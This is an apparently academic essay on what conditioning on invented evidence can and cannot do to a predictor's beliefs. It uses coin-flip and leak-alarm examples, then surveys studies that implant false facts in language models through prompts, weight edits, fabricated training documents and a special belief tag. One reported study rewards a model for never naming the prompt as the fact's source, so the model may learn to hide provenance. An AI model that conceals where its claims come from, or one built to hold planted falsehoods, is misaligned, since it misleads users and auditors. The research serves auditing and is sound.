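The second limit Genewein and colleagues identify concerns tasks absent from pretraining. This is another form of the zero-probability limit. A predictor trained only on coins with a fixed bias assigns zero probability to a source that always alternates between heads and tails. After a prefix of 50 alternating pairs, an ideal predictor of this kind still gives heads a probability of 50%.

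A task is outside what a network has learned only if it requires behaviour that no mixture of the learned tasks provides. A new coin bias does not meet this condition if training covered the whole range of biases, because the network will have learned about coins with biases on either side of it. For a large language model, it is hard to say which tasks meet the condition, because nobody can write down the training distribution.

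A prefix can sometimes briefly imitate a task that is missing from training. Wenliang and colleagues studied predictors trained only on coins that land heads 20% or 70% of the time, and tried to make them predict a 60% coin. A prefix of two heads and one tail gives the next flip a 61% probability of heads. But as real flips from the 60% coin arrive, the predictor assigns increasing probability to the 70% coin, and the imitation fails.

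The limit on mixtures also has exceptions. If the prior already has two separate peaks, a balanced prefix can preserve them. A prefix can also make the predictor less certain. Suppose the prior gives a 99% chance that a coin is fair and a 1% chance that it always lands tails. After seven tails in a row, the chance that it always lands tails is 56%. Evidence cannot increase uncertainty on average, and such a prefix is improbable under the prior, but someone who invents evidence can choose an improbable prefix.

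Other exceptions depend on what the predictor has learned to treat as a message. Genewein and colleagues construct a class of sources that each emit a code for a particular distribution over coins, then produce flips from that distribution. In that class, a prefix containing the right code makes the predictor's distribution exactly the two-coin mixture. In another construction, the source produces longer and longer segments and picks a coin afresh for each one. A prefix can then show some segments from the 20% coin and others from the 80% coin, so that the predictor expects the next segment to come from either. This second method works only over a limited number of future flips and may need a very long prefix.

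They call these constructions artificial, but the second also applies to a universal predictor, which mixes all computable sources and gives simpler ones more weight. The mixture includes every such segmented source, so some prefix will bring the predictor close to any computable target. Whether a short prefix can do so efficiently is an open problem. The Scientist AI prior over theories is similar, so the failure on two coins doesn't carry over to an ideal version of that design.

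### Language models and coin flips

A language model can read both a description of a coin and a record of its flips, but it may give the description little weight. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, told several open models of modest size what percentage of flips landed heads. Models without instruction tuning gave heads a probability of about 60% to 80% whatever the stated percentage. Instruction-tuned models matched the stated percentage better, especially when it was 0% or 100%.

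Examples of flips had more influence. Three were enough to improve the predictions significantly, but even 100 did not remove the error completely. The models all started with a bias toward heads. Their updates then looked roughly Bayesian, except that older flips counted for less. If each flip counts for 95% as much as the one after it, even an endless prefix has the weight of only 20 flips, so such a model never becomes as certain of one coin as the ideal predictor does.

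*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) found larger departures in seven Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models. Across 100 flips, the models usually moved in the right direction but by the wrong amount. Smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, while larger ones often went too far toward 0% or 100%. The ideal limits are therefore only a rough guide to how a prefix will affect a language model of this kind.

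### The best prefix may not resemble its target

Wenliang and colleagues show that the best prefix for making a predictor expect 70% heads often has a different proportion of heads. If the predictor has learned only about coins that land heads 20% or 70% of the time, the best prefix for the 70% coin is all heads, because each head multiplies the odds in favour of that coin by 3.5. Five heads raise its probability from 50% to 99.8%. Someone who found this prefix might assume that it was meant to make the model expect heads every time.

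With a uniform prior, the mismatch is smaller but doesn't disappear. If only the next flip matters and the prefix can have up to ten flips, the best choice is six heads and two tails. That is 75% heads, but the prior acts like one extra head and one extra tail, which brings the prediction to exactly 70%.

Ordinary examples can also be inefficient. In a gambling task with two slot machines, Wenliang and colleagues prompted predictors to play well. The best prompts contained little exploration and mostly repeated the more rewarding choice. An expert player's demonstrations had to be four times as long to lead to the same winnings.

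The best prefix depends on the prior as well as the target, so the text of invented evidence can be a poor guide to its effect. Finding the best prefix by experiment is also unreliable, because many prefixes perform almost equally well. Tests with film reviews and real language models needed about 1,700 reviews to identify the best candidate prompt half the time. The sentiment of the winning prompt didn't always match that of the reviews it was meant to predict.

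### Vectors that correspond to no symbol

Soft prompts avoid some of these limits because they consist of adjustable numbers rather than symbols. A six-position soft prompt has 768 of these numbers, whereas six real flips contain at most six bits. Genewein and colleagues plotted the networks' internal states and found that one direction tracked the number of flips so far and another the proportion of heads. In the Transformer, soft prompts produced states well outside the range that real flips produce, but the later predictions remained stable.

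The Bayesian account does not cover such inputs, since training never assigned them a probability. Soft prompts brought even an untrained Transformer close to the optimum for uniformly random coins, and fairly close for the two-coin mixture, although its performance quickly deteriorated after 50 flips. This network had learned nothing about coins, so the prompt must have been exploiting its circuitry directly rather than selecting among learned tasks. The same method had very little effect on an untrained LSTM.

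It is therefore surprising that soft prompts failed on the mixture in trained networks, as the theory predicts real symbols will. The experiments do not establish a general limit on soft prompts, and Genewein and colleagues consider it an empirical question how much soft prompts can achieve.

A related theorem concerns activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to a network's internal states. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, under practical assumptions, the probability that any text produces exactly the steered states is zero. There are only countably many texts, and they reach only isolated points in a continuous space. The theorem rules out only exact matches between internal states, so a text could still lead to answers similar to the steered model's.

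Superconditioning can reproduce the effect of each of these interventions, because a trained network gives positive probability to each of the finitely many sequences of 100 flips. Conditioning on some event in a larger space could therefore have turned the original coin predictor into the one that Genewein and colleagues obtained by retraining its weights, even though conditioning on a series of flips could not. An auditor who finds a two-coin bias in such a network can rule out a planted prefix of flips as the cause, but not conditioning on a false statement about the coin.

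## Beliefs that move the same way whatever is observed

Every limit so far compares two sets of answers at a single moment. An auditor can also give a model a new reading and watch how its answers change. Some patterns of change are impossible for a model that conditions, whatever false evidence it started from.

### Later answers average back to the present one

The reference model puts the probability of a leak at 6.8%. An alarm raises this to 56.8%, and silence lowers it to 0.76%. The model gives an alarm a probability of 10.8%, so the average of the two later answers, weighted by their probabilities, is

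0.108 × 56.8% + 0.892 × 0.76% = 6.8%.

This is the law of total probability applied to answers given at different times. A Bayesian who expected, on average, to be more confident tomorrow would already be more confident today. Philosophers call this requirement the reflection principle, and statisticians call it the martingale property.

The rule also holds for the model given the invented inspection report. This model assigns a 7.2% chance to an alarm. If its probabilities after an alarm and after no alarm are weighted by 7.2% and 92.8%, they average to 2.6%, the probability it started with.

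Suppose a suspect model starts at 6.8% and goes to 5% on an alarm and 0.5% on silence. Any weighted average of 5% and 0.5% lies between them, so no probability of an alarm can make that average 6.8%. The model therefore cannot have conditioned on the same fixed event, true or invented, in all three answers. Either change alone would be possible, since by the theorem on superconditioning some event could take a model from 6.8% to 5%, for example.

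Huttegger proves the general rule. Take a prior P and a set of possible posteriors P₁, …, Pₙ. They can all result from conditioning on mutually exclusive alternatives in some larger space if and only if there are weights B₁, …, Bₙ, none negative and summing to one, such that for every state ω

P(ω) = B₁ × P₁(ω) + … + Bₙ × Pₙ(ω).

One direction follows from the law of total probability. For the other, we adapt the proof for a single posterior by splitting each state ω into n copies and giving copy i the probability Bᵢ × Pᵢ(ω). Conditioning on all the copies numbered i then gives Pᵢ, and the weight Bᵢ is the probability of that evidence.

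To apply the test, an auditor must cover every possible input. If the alarm's display can also show a fault code, and the model's belief rises to 90% when it does, then beliefs of 5% and 0.5% are no longer suspicious. A fault code with a probability of about 6.5% would restore the average.

This kind of distortion can sometimes be detected without knowing the model's starting answer. Huttegger shows that two sets of posteriors can share a prior only if some weighted average of the first set equals some weighted average of the second. Suppose the model puts the probability of a leak at 5% or 0.5% after checking the alarm, and at 12% or 8% after checking a pressure gauge instead. No starting probability fits both, because the first pair requires one between 0.5% and 5% and the second requires one between 8% and 12%. A gambler could exploit this with two copies of the model and a ticket that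 pays a dollar if there is a leak. The first copy will sell the ticket for 6 cents whatever the alarm does, and the second will buy it for 7 cents whatever the gauge shows.

A model that passes this test may still be badly wrong. In an example Huttegger discusses, someone will end up in one of two states of belief, and in each is 90% sure of being in the other. Those beliefs are plainly defective, but a suitable prior lies between them, so conditioning on some event could have produced them.

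### Fresh evidence for every input

The suspect model could still be conditioning on invented evidence if that evidence changes with the input. After an alarm, the invented evidence might be a note that reaches every dry plant and one in 25 of the leaking ones, which gives a 5% chance of a leak. After silence, it might be a weaker note that reaches every dry plant and two-thirds of the leaking ones, which gives a 0.5% chance.

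These two notes can count as the single event "the first note if the alarm sounds, the second if it doesn't". A model that conditioned on this event from the start would give the same answers as the suspect model after each reading. But before the reading, it would put the probability of a leak at 0.7%. The suspect model can be distinguished by its starting answer of 6.8%, which doesn't take the notes into account.

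Evidence invented to suit the input can be simple. Suppose the prior gives a one in a million chance that someone has wired the alarm in reverse, so that it sounds in 5% of leaking plants and 90% of dry ones. A false report of reversed wiring, which has a surprisal of about 20 bits, makes an alarm evidence against a leak and silence evidence for one. Now suppose a model sees the reading first and then assumes whichever wiring makes that reading more likely. The alarm has an 84% chance of sounding with reversed wiring and an 11% chance with normal wiring, so the model assumes reversed wiring if the alarm sounds and normal wiring if it stays silent.

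| Probability of a leak | Before the reading | After an alarm | After silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 6.8% | 56.8% | 0.76% |
| False report: "inspection passed" | 2.6% | 32.3% | 0.28% |
| False report: "alarm wired in reverse" | 6.8% | 0.40% | 40.9% |
| Whichever wiring fits the reading better | 6.8% | 0.40% | 0.76% |

The first three rows average correctly, each with its own probability of an alarm. In the last row, both readings are reassuring.

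People often reason like this. In *Weighting Competing Models*, Aina and Schneider (2026) showed participants a signal and two accounts of how it might have arisen. A random draw had determined which account was true. Participants were also told what each account implied, so they only had to weigh the two. The most common response, about a third of all answers, was to adopt the better-fitting account completely, while only 8% of answers matched Bayesian updating. Some participants saw the same pair of accounts twice, with a different signal each time. In half of these cases, both of their answers were on the same side of the prior. Participants had no stake in the result, so wishful thinking is an unlikely explanation.

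### Familiar biases that pass

Most well-known biases in human reasoning would pass this test. Bohren and Hauser (2024), in *Behavioral Foundations of Model Misspecification*, ask when a biased reasoner behaves like a Bayesian who has a wrong idea of how signals arise. They distinguish the updating rule, which gives the reasoner's belief after each signal, from the forecast, which gives the probabilities the reasoner assigns beforehand to ending up with each belief. An economist can measure both.

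An updating rule on its own fits some wrong model exactly when the prior lies strictly inside the range that the posteriors span. For a yes-or-no question, this means that some signal raises the probability and another lowers it, unless no signal changes it at all. A forecast on its own fits exactly when its average equals the prior, which is more demanding. A rule and a forecast fit the same wrong model if the forecast meets this condition and the beliefs the reasoner expects are the ones that can actually occur. That model is then essentially unique, and Bayes' rule run backwards gives it:

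assumed probability of a signal in a state = posterior of the state × forecast probability of the signal ÷ prior of the state.

A reasoner who underreacts might move only half as far as the evidence warrants, raising the probability of a leak from 6.8% to 31.8% after an alarm and lowering it to 3.8% after silence. If the forecast gives an alarm its true probability of 10.8%, then by the formula this reasoner behaves like a Bayesian who thinks the alarm sounds in 50% of leaking plants and 7.9% of dry ones, when the true figures are 90% and 5%. Conditioning on a false report that the alarm is unreliable could have the same effect.

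Conditioning on invented evidence can produce underreaction and overreaction, because they change how far a belief moves but not in which direction. Bohren and Hauser find that it can also produce confirmation bias and many forms of partisan bias. The clearest example of a distortion it cannot produce is a rule that moves belief toward the same state after every signal.

Some biases pass or fail depending on their strength. A reasoner with base-rate neglect gives too little weight to the prior, for example by raising the prior odds to a power below one. With a power of 0.5, an alarm raises the probability of a leak from 6.8% to 82.9% and silence lowers it to 2.8%, which passes. With a power of 0.1, an alarm raises it to 93.3% and silence raises it to 7.5%, which fails because both observations move it up. But a Bayesian who started at 43.5% would give the same two answers, so a planted report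 could explain them if the report did not affect the model's starting answer of 6.8%. Bohren and Hauser also allow for reasoners whose real prior differs from the official one.

The test is harder to pass with several questions, because the same weights have to work for all of them. If a model's probability of a leak goes from 6.8% to 40% after an alarm and 2% after no alarm, the two average to 6.8% only if the probability of an alarm is 12.6%. If its probability of a defective seal goes from 10% to 30% or 8% in the same two cases, the probability of an alarm has to be 9.1%. Each question passes on its own, but they fail together because they require different alarm probabilities.

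A bias that could come from a wrong model may have another source. *Variational Bayes and non-Bayesian Updating* (Strzalecki, 2024) derives underreaction and overreaction from the objective a reasoner optimizes. Bayesian updating is the best compromise between staying close to the prior and fitting the data when the two count equally. A reasoner underreacts if fit counts for less and overreacts if it counts for more, with no false belief about the alarm in either case. Some statisticians deliberately give the data less weight to guard against errors in their models. *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (Bervoets, Faure and Renou, 2024) also shows that some non-Bayesian rules do better than Bayesian updating when the model is wrong, so a departure from conditioning is not always a fault.

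### When one alarm moves two models apart

The suspect model and the reference model may also respond to the same reading in opposite directions. Whether invented evidence can explain this depends on the causal structure.

In *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) consider two people who agree on which variables in a network affect which, and how strongly, but disagree about the root variables, which have no causes in the network. Both people observe the same data D and multiply their odds for a hypothesis H by the Bayes factor, P(D | H)/P(D | not H). Belief in H rises if this ratio is above one and falls if it is below one.

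Jern and colleagues sort eight small networks into two families. In the first family, which has five networks, every path from a root to the data D passes through the hypothesis H. Once H is fixed, beliefs about the roots no longer affect the probability of D, so both people use the same ratio and their beliefs about H must move in the same direction. The other three networks have a path from a root to the data that bypasses H, so P(D | H) is an average over the possible values of another variable. People who disagree about that variable can have ratios on opposite sides of one.

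For example, suppose a high cholesterol reading is most likely if a patient has disease 1 and low blood sugar, or disease 2 and high blood sugar. Two doctors who disagree about the patient's blood sugar can then draw opposite conclusions from the same reading. When Jern and colleagues drew the probabilities in the second family at random, the two people's beliefs moved further apart in 5% to 12% of trials.

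At the plant, the seal affects the alarm only through the leak, so a false report about the seal belongs to the first family. An alarm multiplies the odds of a leak by 0.9/0.05, or 18, in both the reference model and the distorted one. If a suspect model's probability of a leak falls when the alarm sounds, a false belief about the seal cannot be the reason, but a false belief about the wiring can, because the wiring affects the alarm other than through the leak.

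### Predictable polarization

Jern and colleagues use the second family to reinterpret a 1979 experiment in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same two conflicting studies and both became more convinced of their own view. Suppose Alice is 80% sure that the death penalty deters crime but gives only a 20% chance that most experts think so. Bob's numbers are the reverse. Both assume that if the experts are right, each study has a 90% chance of supporting the truth, and that if the experts are wrong, their bias makes each study equally likely to support either side. Conflicting studies are therefore evidence that the experts are wrong. Alice thinks the experts probably reject deterrence, so she becomes more confident in it, while Bob becomes more confident that the death penalty does not deter crime. Jern and colleagues offer this as one possible explanation and do not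 claim that the participants reasoned this way.

*Rational Polarization* (Dorst 2023) points out that people like Alice and Bob could not have predicted which way their beliefs would move, because other evidence would have moved them the other way. This holds under the probabilities that Jern and colleagues chose.

| Result of the two studies | Probability | Alice's belief in deterrence | Bob's belief in deterrence |
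|---|---|---|---|
| Both find deterrence | 30.1% | 96.1% | 46.3% |
| They conflict | 39.8% | 87.7% | 12.3% |
| Neither finds deterrence | 30.1% | 53.7% | 3.9% |
| Weighted average | | 80% | 20% |

Dorst argues that real polarization is often predictable, even by the people it affects. In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen was choosing between graduate study at Oxford and at Harvard. Most students at Oxford accepted the distinction between truths of meaning and truths of fact, and most at Harvard rejected it. Cohen had no view yet, but he could predict which one he would adopt at each university, although his choice of university was no evidence either way. Such a predictable shift breaks the averaging rule. Someone who conditions on the true answer to a fixed question cannot break that rule, whatever their background beliefs.

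Dorst concludes that such changes can be rational only if the evidence is ambiguous, meaning that it is rational to be unsure how to respond to it. In one example, Haley has seven seconds to decide whether some letters with gaps can form a word, and starts at 50%. There is a 1/4 chance that she finds a word, a 1/4 chance that there is one she misses, and a 1/2 chance that there is none. On the standard account, she becomes certain if she finds a word and otherwise drops to 1/3, which averages to 1/2. Dorst suggests that a missed word can still leave traces, because the letters look word-like, and that she should then rise to 2/3 without being sure that this is the right response. The average is now

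1/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 0.58.

Haley can expect her confidence to rise, even though the new rule is never less accurate than the standard one and is sometimes more accurate. Huttegger doubts that situations without clear-cut alternatives count as learning, partly because they let people set up inquiries biased in advance towards the answer they want.

Haley's case also shows why the weights matter. Her starting point of 50% lies between 33% and 100%, so some weights, such as 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3, bring the average back to it. An auditor who saw her answers but not how often each occurred would find nothing wrong.

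### Drift in language models

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, included the averaging equation among ten checks on forecasts. They asked for the conditional probabilities as hypothetical questions, so a failure means that forecasts made at the same time are inconsistent with each other. They also built a forecaster that adjusts its answers to satisfy chosen checks. It did better on those checks but not on others, and its forecasts were no more accurate.

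In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) had six models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, reason about forecasting questions, contested opinions and the acceptance of research papers. A second model rated how much confidence the text expressed at each step. If the averaging rule holds, the starting belief should not predict the change. In 51 of 54 set-ups with step-by-step reasoning, higher starting beliefs predicted larger increases. The average slope was 0.04 for forecasting and 0.10 for contested opinions. At a slope of 0.10, two beliefs 50 points apart would be about 55 points apart one step later.

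Such a drift does not by itself rule out a fixed false belief, because the averaging rule uses the model's own probabilities, while a test on real cases uses the true frequencies. The model with the invented inspection report gives an alarm a probability of 7.2%, but the alarm sounds in 10.8% of plants. Across real plants, the model's average probability of a leak therefore rises from 2.6% to 3.7% after the reading, and anyone with the reference model could have predicted this. Similarly, a language model that begins with overly cautious answers and then corrects them would have a positive slope. Both this correction and the kind of update Dorst defends would make the model more accurate. In forecasting, however, He and colleagues found that set-ups with larger slopes tended to be less accurate, which counts against both explanations. They found no such link for paper reviews.

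Drawing the inputs from the model itself avoids the mismatch with true frequencies. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly while seeing its earlier answers. Those answers contain no new information about the world, so the average probability of each option should stay constant. Instead, the average shifted noticeably over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Starting the sequence with five answers that the model had given independently removed most of the shift.

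Even this drift is compatible with conditioning. A model that writes one token at a time automatically satisfies the averaging rule for any particular future answer, such as the fifth. Kim and colleagues found that the model's fifth answer has a different distribution from its first, which is a problem only if both answers are meant to express the same belief about the question. Conditioning on a false fact could leave such a drift in place if the prior over sequences of answers already contained it.

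## What language models do with invented facts

Someone who wants a language model to accept a false fact can state it in the prompt, train the model on fabricated documents that treat it as true, or edit the model's weights directly.

A prompt comes closest to conditioning, because a language model's output is always a probability given the text so far. But the model conditions on a sentence appearing in the prompt, not on its being true, and how strongly the first supports the second depends on the prior. Training on documents resembles conditioning less closely. A network trained on enough data can approach an ideal Bayesian predictor, as the coin-flip predictors did, but nothing guarantees that a few thousand extra training steps on one topic will have the same effect as conditioning. A direct edit uses no evidence. It adjusts the weights until the model gives a new answer to one question,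 and any changes to its other answers are side effects.

### One edited fact and its consequences

Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, built a small world in which they could calculate what a false fact ought to change. They used the Wikidata database to generate 204 million tokens of simple sentences about people, places and organisations. Some properties depend on others. For example, where someone studied affects their likely occupation, and where they were born affects their likely citizenship.

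They trained a Transformer with 83 million parameters on these sentences until it had memorized more than 90% of the 100,000 underlying facts. They also fitted a Bayesian model, which works mostly by counting, to the same sentences. Then they gave both models a false fact, such as that Grace Stone Coates studied at San Salvador University. The Bayesian model counted this as new, heavily weighted evidence, and its most likely occupation for her changed from Hollywood producer to politician. They updated the Transformer by briefly finetuning a small part of its weights, a method that performs about as well as specialised editing techniques. The Transformer learned the new university, but its answer for her occupation did not change to politician.

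The table covers the edits that should have changed the answer to a dependent question.

| | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the edited fact | 90% | 100% |
| Correct on the dependent fact | 97% | 1% |
| Correct on the edited property for another subject | 91% | 90% |
| Average error in the probability of the dependent fact | 0.34 | 0.59 |

Accuracy on the dependent fact collapsed because the edit changed the right answer and the model almost never gave the new one. Across all edits, including those that should not have changed the answer, accuracy on the dependent fact fell from 93% to 76%.

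The edit accounts for only part of this Transformer's departure from Bayesian reasoning. Even before any edit, its probabilities for negated sentences violated the probability axioms by 0.22 on average. After an edit, it didn't reliably accept the sentence stating that the new fact "is true". Hase and colleagues also ask why a few steps of next-word training should amount to rational belief revision, since pretraining uses a fixed set of texts and never requires a model to revise anything.

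At the chemical plant, a comparable edit would lower the probability of a defective seal from 10% to 1.2% but leave the probability of a leak at 6.8%. If the model still gives leak rates of 50% for defective seals and 2% for sound ones, its answers contradict one another, and conditioning could not have caused that. If it now gives sound seals a leak rate of about 6%, the answers can be coherent, and conditioning could have produced them from evidence that the seal is probably sound and that sound seals leak more than expected. The probability of such evidence beforehand could have been at most 29%, compared with 91% for evidence about the seal alone.

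A changed fact with unchanged consequences therefore points to an edit, but an auditor should check the conditional probabilities before ruling out evidence.

### Fabricated documents

Later work found the same failure in a model more than 800 times as large, and also found a training method that largely avoids it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, usually one at a time. They sorted the facts into four grades of plausibility.

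| Grade | What stands against the fact | Example |
|---|---|---|
| After the knowledge cutoff | Nothing in the training data | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 |
| Before the knowledge cutoff | Reports of a recent event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 |
| Subtle | Technical knowledge | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air |
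| Egregious | Basic science or history | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

For each fact, they compared prompting, editing and training. For prompting, Claude wrote 20 persuasive system prompts, and they kept the most effective one. For editing, they broke each story into single-sentence claims and then applied AlphaEdit, which changes the weights that link a subject to an object. For training, a language model described a world in which the fact is true, then wrote 40,000 documents from that world, such as news articles and textbook passages, each about 500 tokens long. They finetuned Llama on these documents together with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

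Tests of generality used tasks in which the fact matters but is never mentioned. For the false fact that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, the model had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Models given a persuasive prompt and models trained on documents mostly used the false temperature or its consequences. The edited models mostly didn't, and giving AlphaEdit more rewordings of each claim did not consistently improve the results.

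Slocum and colleagues told the models that they had just been finetuned on something false and should answer from first principles. They also had a second model argue against the false fact for four turns. The prompted models often gave the fact up, while the document-trained models generally kept it, except for some egregious facts. Even when Qwen3-32B, trained in the same way, could reason for up to 1,200 tokens, it changed sides mid-reasoning in at most 10% of cases.

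They then examined the models' internal activations with simple classifiers called linear probes. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements classified most of the implanted facts as true, whether the facts came from a prompt or from documents. In a stricter test, they trained a smaller Llama model on 20 false facts and 20 true ones, then used probes to search for any single direction in the activations that separated implanted falsehoods from truths. These probes identified most of the false facts, but missed all those dated after the knowledge cutoff and three of the five dated before it.

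A model trained on the egregious fact that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticise a passage that stated it. A Bayesian might take the request for criticism as a hint that the passage contains an error, and so reasonably become less confident in the law. But a Bayesian that had conditioned on the law itself would give it probability 1, and no hint could lower that.

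### Why implausible facts stay brittle

The results fit the idea that less likely facts need less likely evidence, which carries more bits of information. The untrained model's log-probability for the false answer predicted how well training would instill the fact, with an r² near 0.6 on most tests. The model's rating of the fact's plausibility, from 1 to 10, was a weaker predictor. Belief typically appeared after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and egregious facts gained the most from additional documents.

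However, a Bayesian who treated the documents as independent reports would easily come to believe the egregious facts. If each of 40,000 documents raised the odds of a fact by 1%, together they would supply about 570 bits of evidence, and about 40 bits are enough to bring a one-in-a-trillion claim to even odds.

A more suspicious Bayesian would allow for the possibility that the documents were forged. Suppose such a collection would certainly exist if the fact were true, and would have a one in 1,000 chance of existing if it were false. The collection can then multiply the odds of the fact by at most 1,000, however many documents it contains. A fact that started at a probability of 1% rises to 91%, while one that started at one in a million rises only to 0.1%. Models in the experiments roughly follow this pattern, accepting plausible facts but not absurd ones.

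But this Bayesian's beliefs would depend heavily on where the documents came from, and the trained models' beliefs did not. Slocum and colleagues replaced the fictional people and institutions in the documents with famous ones, or removed them, and found no strong effect. They also put a notice at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and was meant to make language models believe something false. For the Bayesian, that notice should return the probability of the 1% fact to 1% or less, because it confirms that the documents were forged. In the trained models, the notices weakened belief only in the egregious facts and had little or no effect on the others, even though the models could easily identify the documents as false when asked.

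The brittleness of implausible facts doesn't show that training works like conditioning, because small adjustments to the weights would also take longer to overturn a firmly held answer than a weakly held one, whether or not training accounts for evidence correctly.

The model did not come to believe the facts when it was trained on conversations whose system prompt described them as false and told it to pretend they were true. Without that prompt, the model answered truthfully again. Slocum and colleagues suggest that this training changed only how the model plays a role.

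New text can also override implanted beliefs. When a simulated web search returned a full account of the truth, the document-trained models often abandoned the false fact. A search that returned the false account moved the untrained model about as much toward the false fact. The models gave great weight to authoritative text in the prompt whether it was true or false, so abandoning the false fact may not be a sign of healthy updating.

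Training on a false fact can also affect unrelated text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports readable traces of the training in the activations of models trained on fabricated documents about five false facts, including the cake temperature. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, such traces appeared even on unrelated web text, and some models brought up the implanted subject unprompted. One inserted a drug from its training documents into advice about a novel, though conditioning on the drug's approval gives no obvious reason to mention it there. Mixing in ordinary web pages reduced the effect, as did starting each fabricated document with a fixed marker that the model didn't have to learn to predict.

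### A tag whose contents count as true

Training a new model for every false fact is slow. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train a single model that would believe anything placed inside a special tag in its prompt. They collected 10,280 false facts from 31 subject areas and had language models write documents about each one. They then trained the model to predict each document from a prompt with that document's fact in the tag, and tested it by putting new facts in the tag.

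This is probably the closest current practice comes to conditioning on an arbitrary statement. The tag works like the learned codes that can indicate to a coin-flip predictor which coins to expect. The model learns from thousands of examples that whatever is in the tag is true in the text that follows. After that, it only has to predict text given its prompt.

The main measure, the belief rate, is the share of responses that act on the invented fact without citing the prompt as its source. The main experiments used Qwen3-8B. On simple questions about unseen facts from the same generator as the training facts, the belief rate was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. It rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training facts. On false claims from two public datasets, the rate was lower, rising from about 0.16 after 100 facts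 to about 0.6 after 4,000.

The model often inferred what would follow from an invented fact. Given a tag stating that Bill Gates founded Apple in Seattle in 1995, it calculated that the company would be 28 years old in 2023. Another model in the study, OLMo-2-7B, had to reconcile the same tag with Apple's own history page, which gives Cupertino and 1976. It attributed the discrepancy to a 2006 rebranding that it had made up. A reasoner who is certain of a falsehood has to explain away contrary evidence in a similar way.

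The tag worked nearly as well as separate training on each fact for questions about causes and for rough numerical estimates, except with events after the knowledge cutoff. The number of bits needed to overcome earlier knowledge doesn't explain this exception, because the model had no earlier knowledge of these events. It tended to attribute them to the prompt.

Belief was weaker when the model was challenged. Sutradhar and Roger asked the model about the tagged fact, then told it twice that reliable sources said the opposite. The original model still asserted the fact at the end of 0.6% of conversations, and the tag-trained model did so in 47%. Models trained separately on each fact did so more often still. Model size may also be an obstacle. After similar training, Qwen3.6-27B followed the tag about 90% of the time, but at most 20% of its responses followed it without citing the prompt.

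To reduce such citations, Sutradhar and Roger added a stage of reinforcement learning. The model earned a reward if it acted on the fact and never named the tag or the system prompt as the source, even in its reasoning. This raised the share that survived push-back to 55%. But the reward measures almost the same thing as the belief rate, so the model may have learned to hide where the fact came from without believing it any more. They warn that this makes their measure harder to trust. In one unsuccessful run with a higher learning rate, the model almost stopped reasoning and reached a belief rate of 1.0.

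For this reason they also examined the model's internal states with the Jacobian lens, which translates activations in the middle layers into the words they point toward. They counted how many of the top ten words were ones such as "false", "wrong" or "mistaken". At the end of the tag, the original model averaged 0.53 of these words for a false fact and 0.01 for a true one. The tag-trained model averaged 0.01 for both.

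That suggests the model no longer registers the tagged fact as false, but the training also lowered the count for untagged false statements in the system prompt, from 1.74 in the original model to between 0.31 and 0.34 in the trained ones. The count also did not predict which facts the tag-trained model would defend. A tendency to abandon facts with more of these words under push-back appeared only after reinforcement learning (rank correlation −0.37).

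In another test, models judged whether various things were real or fictional. Some, such as a mineral called "orrenite", were inventions the models could never have read about. The original model gave these a 0.8% probability of being real. The average was 34% across 25 models that were each trained on documents about a single false fact, and the figure was 12% for the tag-trained model. Confidence that real things were real barely changed.

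A false founding date for Apple has no bearing on whether orrenite exists, so conditioning on the date should leave the probability that it exists at 0.8%. Conditioning on fabricated documents about the date could raise that probability, because the documents can present many invented names as real. A Bayesian who trusted them might reasonably conclude that the world contains more unfamiliar things than expected. Training a model on documents about one falsehood may therefore give it evidence for many others.

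### Do language models update as Bayes' rule requires?

The limits on conditioning are exact only for a system that conditions on its evidence. Several studies from 2026 tested how closely language models approximate conditioning, and the results depend heavily on whether the model reasons before answering.

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, first looked for sets of answers that would let a gambler guarantee a profit. They asked three models about future events, such as whether a film would score at least 95% on a review site, and about logically related events. When they asked each question in a separate chat, more than half the sets of answers were exploitable for almost every model and type of question. When they asked the related questions in one chat, the figure fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one case in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. Even a slight inconsistency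 permits a sure profit, so the high rate in separate chats doesn't contradict the small average gaps that Potash found in the best models across separate calls.

Potash's rewordings also separated noise from lasting incoherence. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had equally large average gaps, but GLM's mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, while Gemini's tended to persist. DeepSeek V4-Pro was almost exact on most items and consistently wrong on a few, even when the prompt stated every probability. Conditioning a coherent prior can't produce lasting incoherence, but Gemini and DeepSeek showed it even though nobody had tampered with them. An auditor who finds it in a suspect model therefore needs to know whether it was there before the suspected tampering.

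Other studies found partial agreement with Bayes' rule. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), large models' beliefs correlated moderately with the correct posteriors, but the models still departed from Bayes' rule when the prompt told them to follow it. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models updated their beliefs in a roughly Bayesian way, but did so less well as long games went on. In the early rounds, the models' internal beliefs followed Bayes' rule more closely than their stated ones. Samanta and colleagues similarly found that larger models were better at inferring a hidden quantity but not reliably better at using it to predict outcomes.

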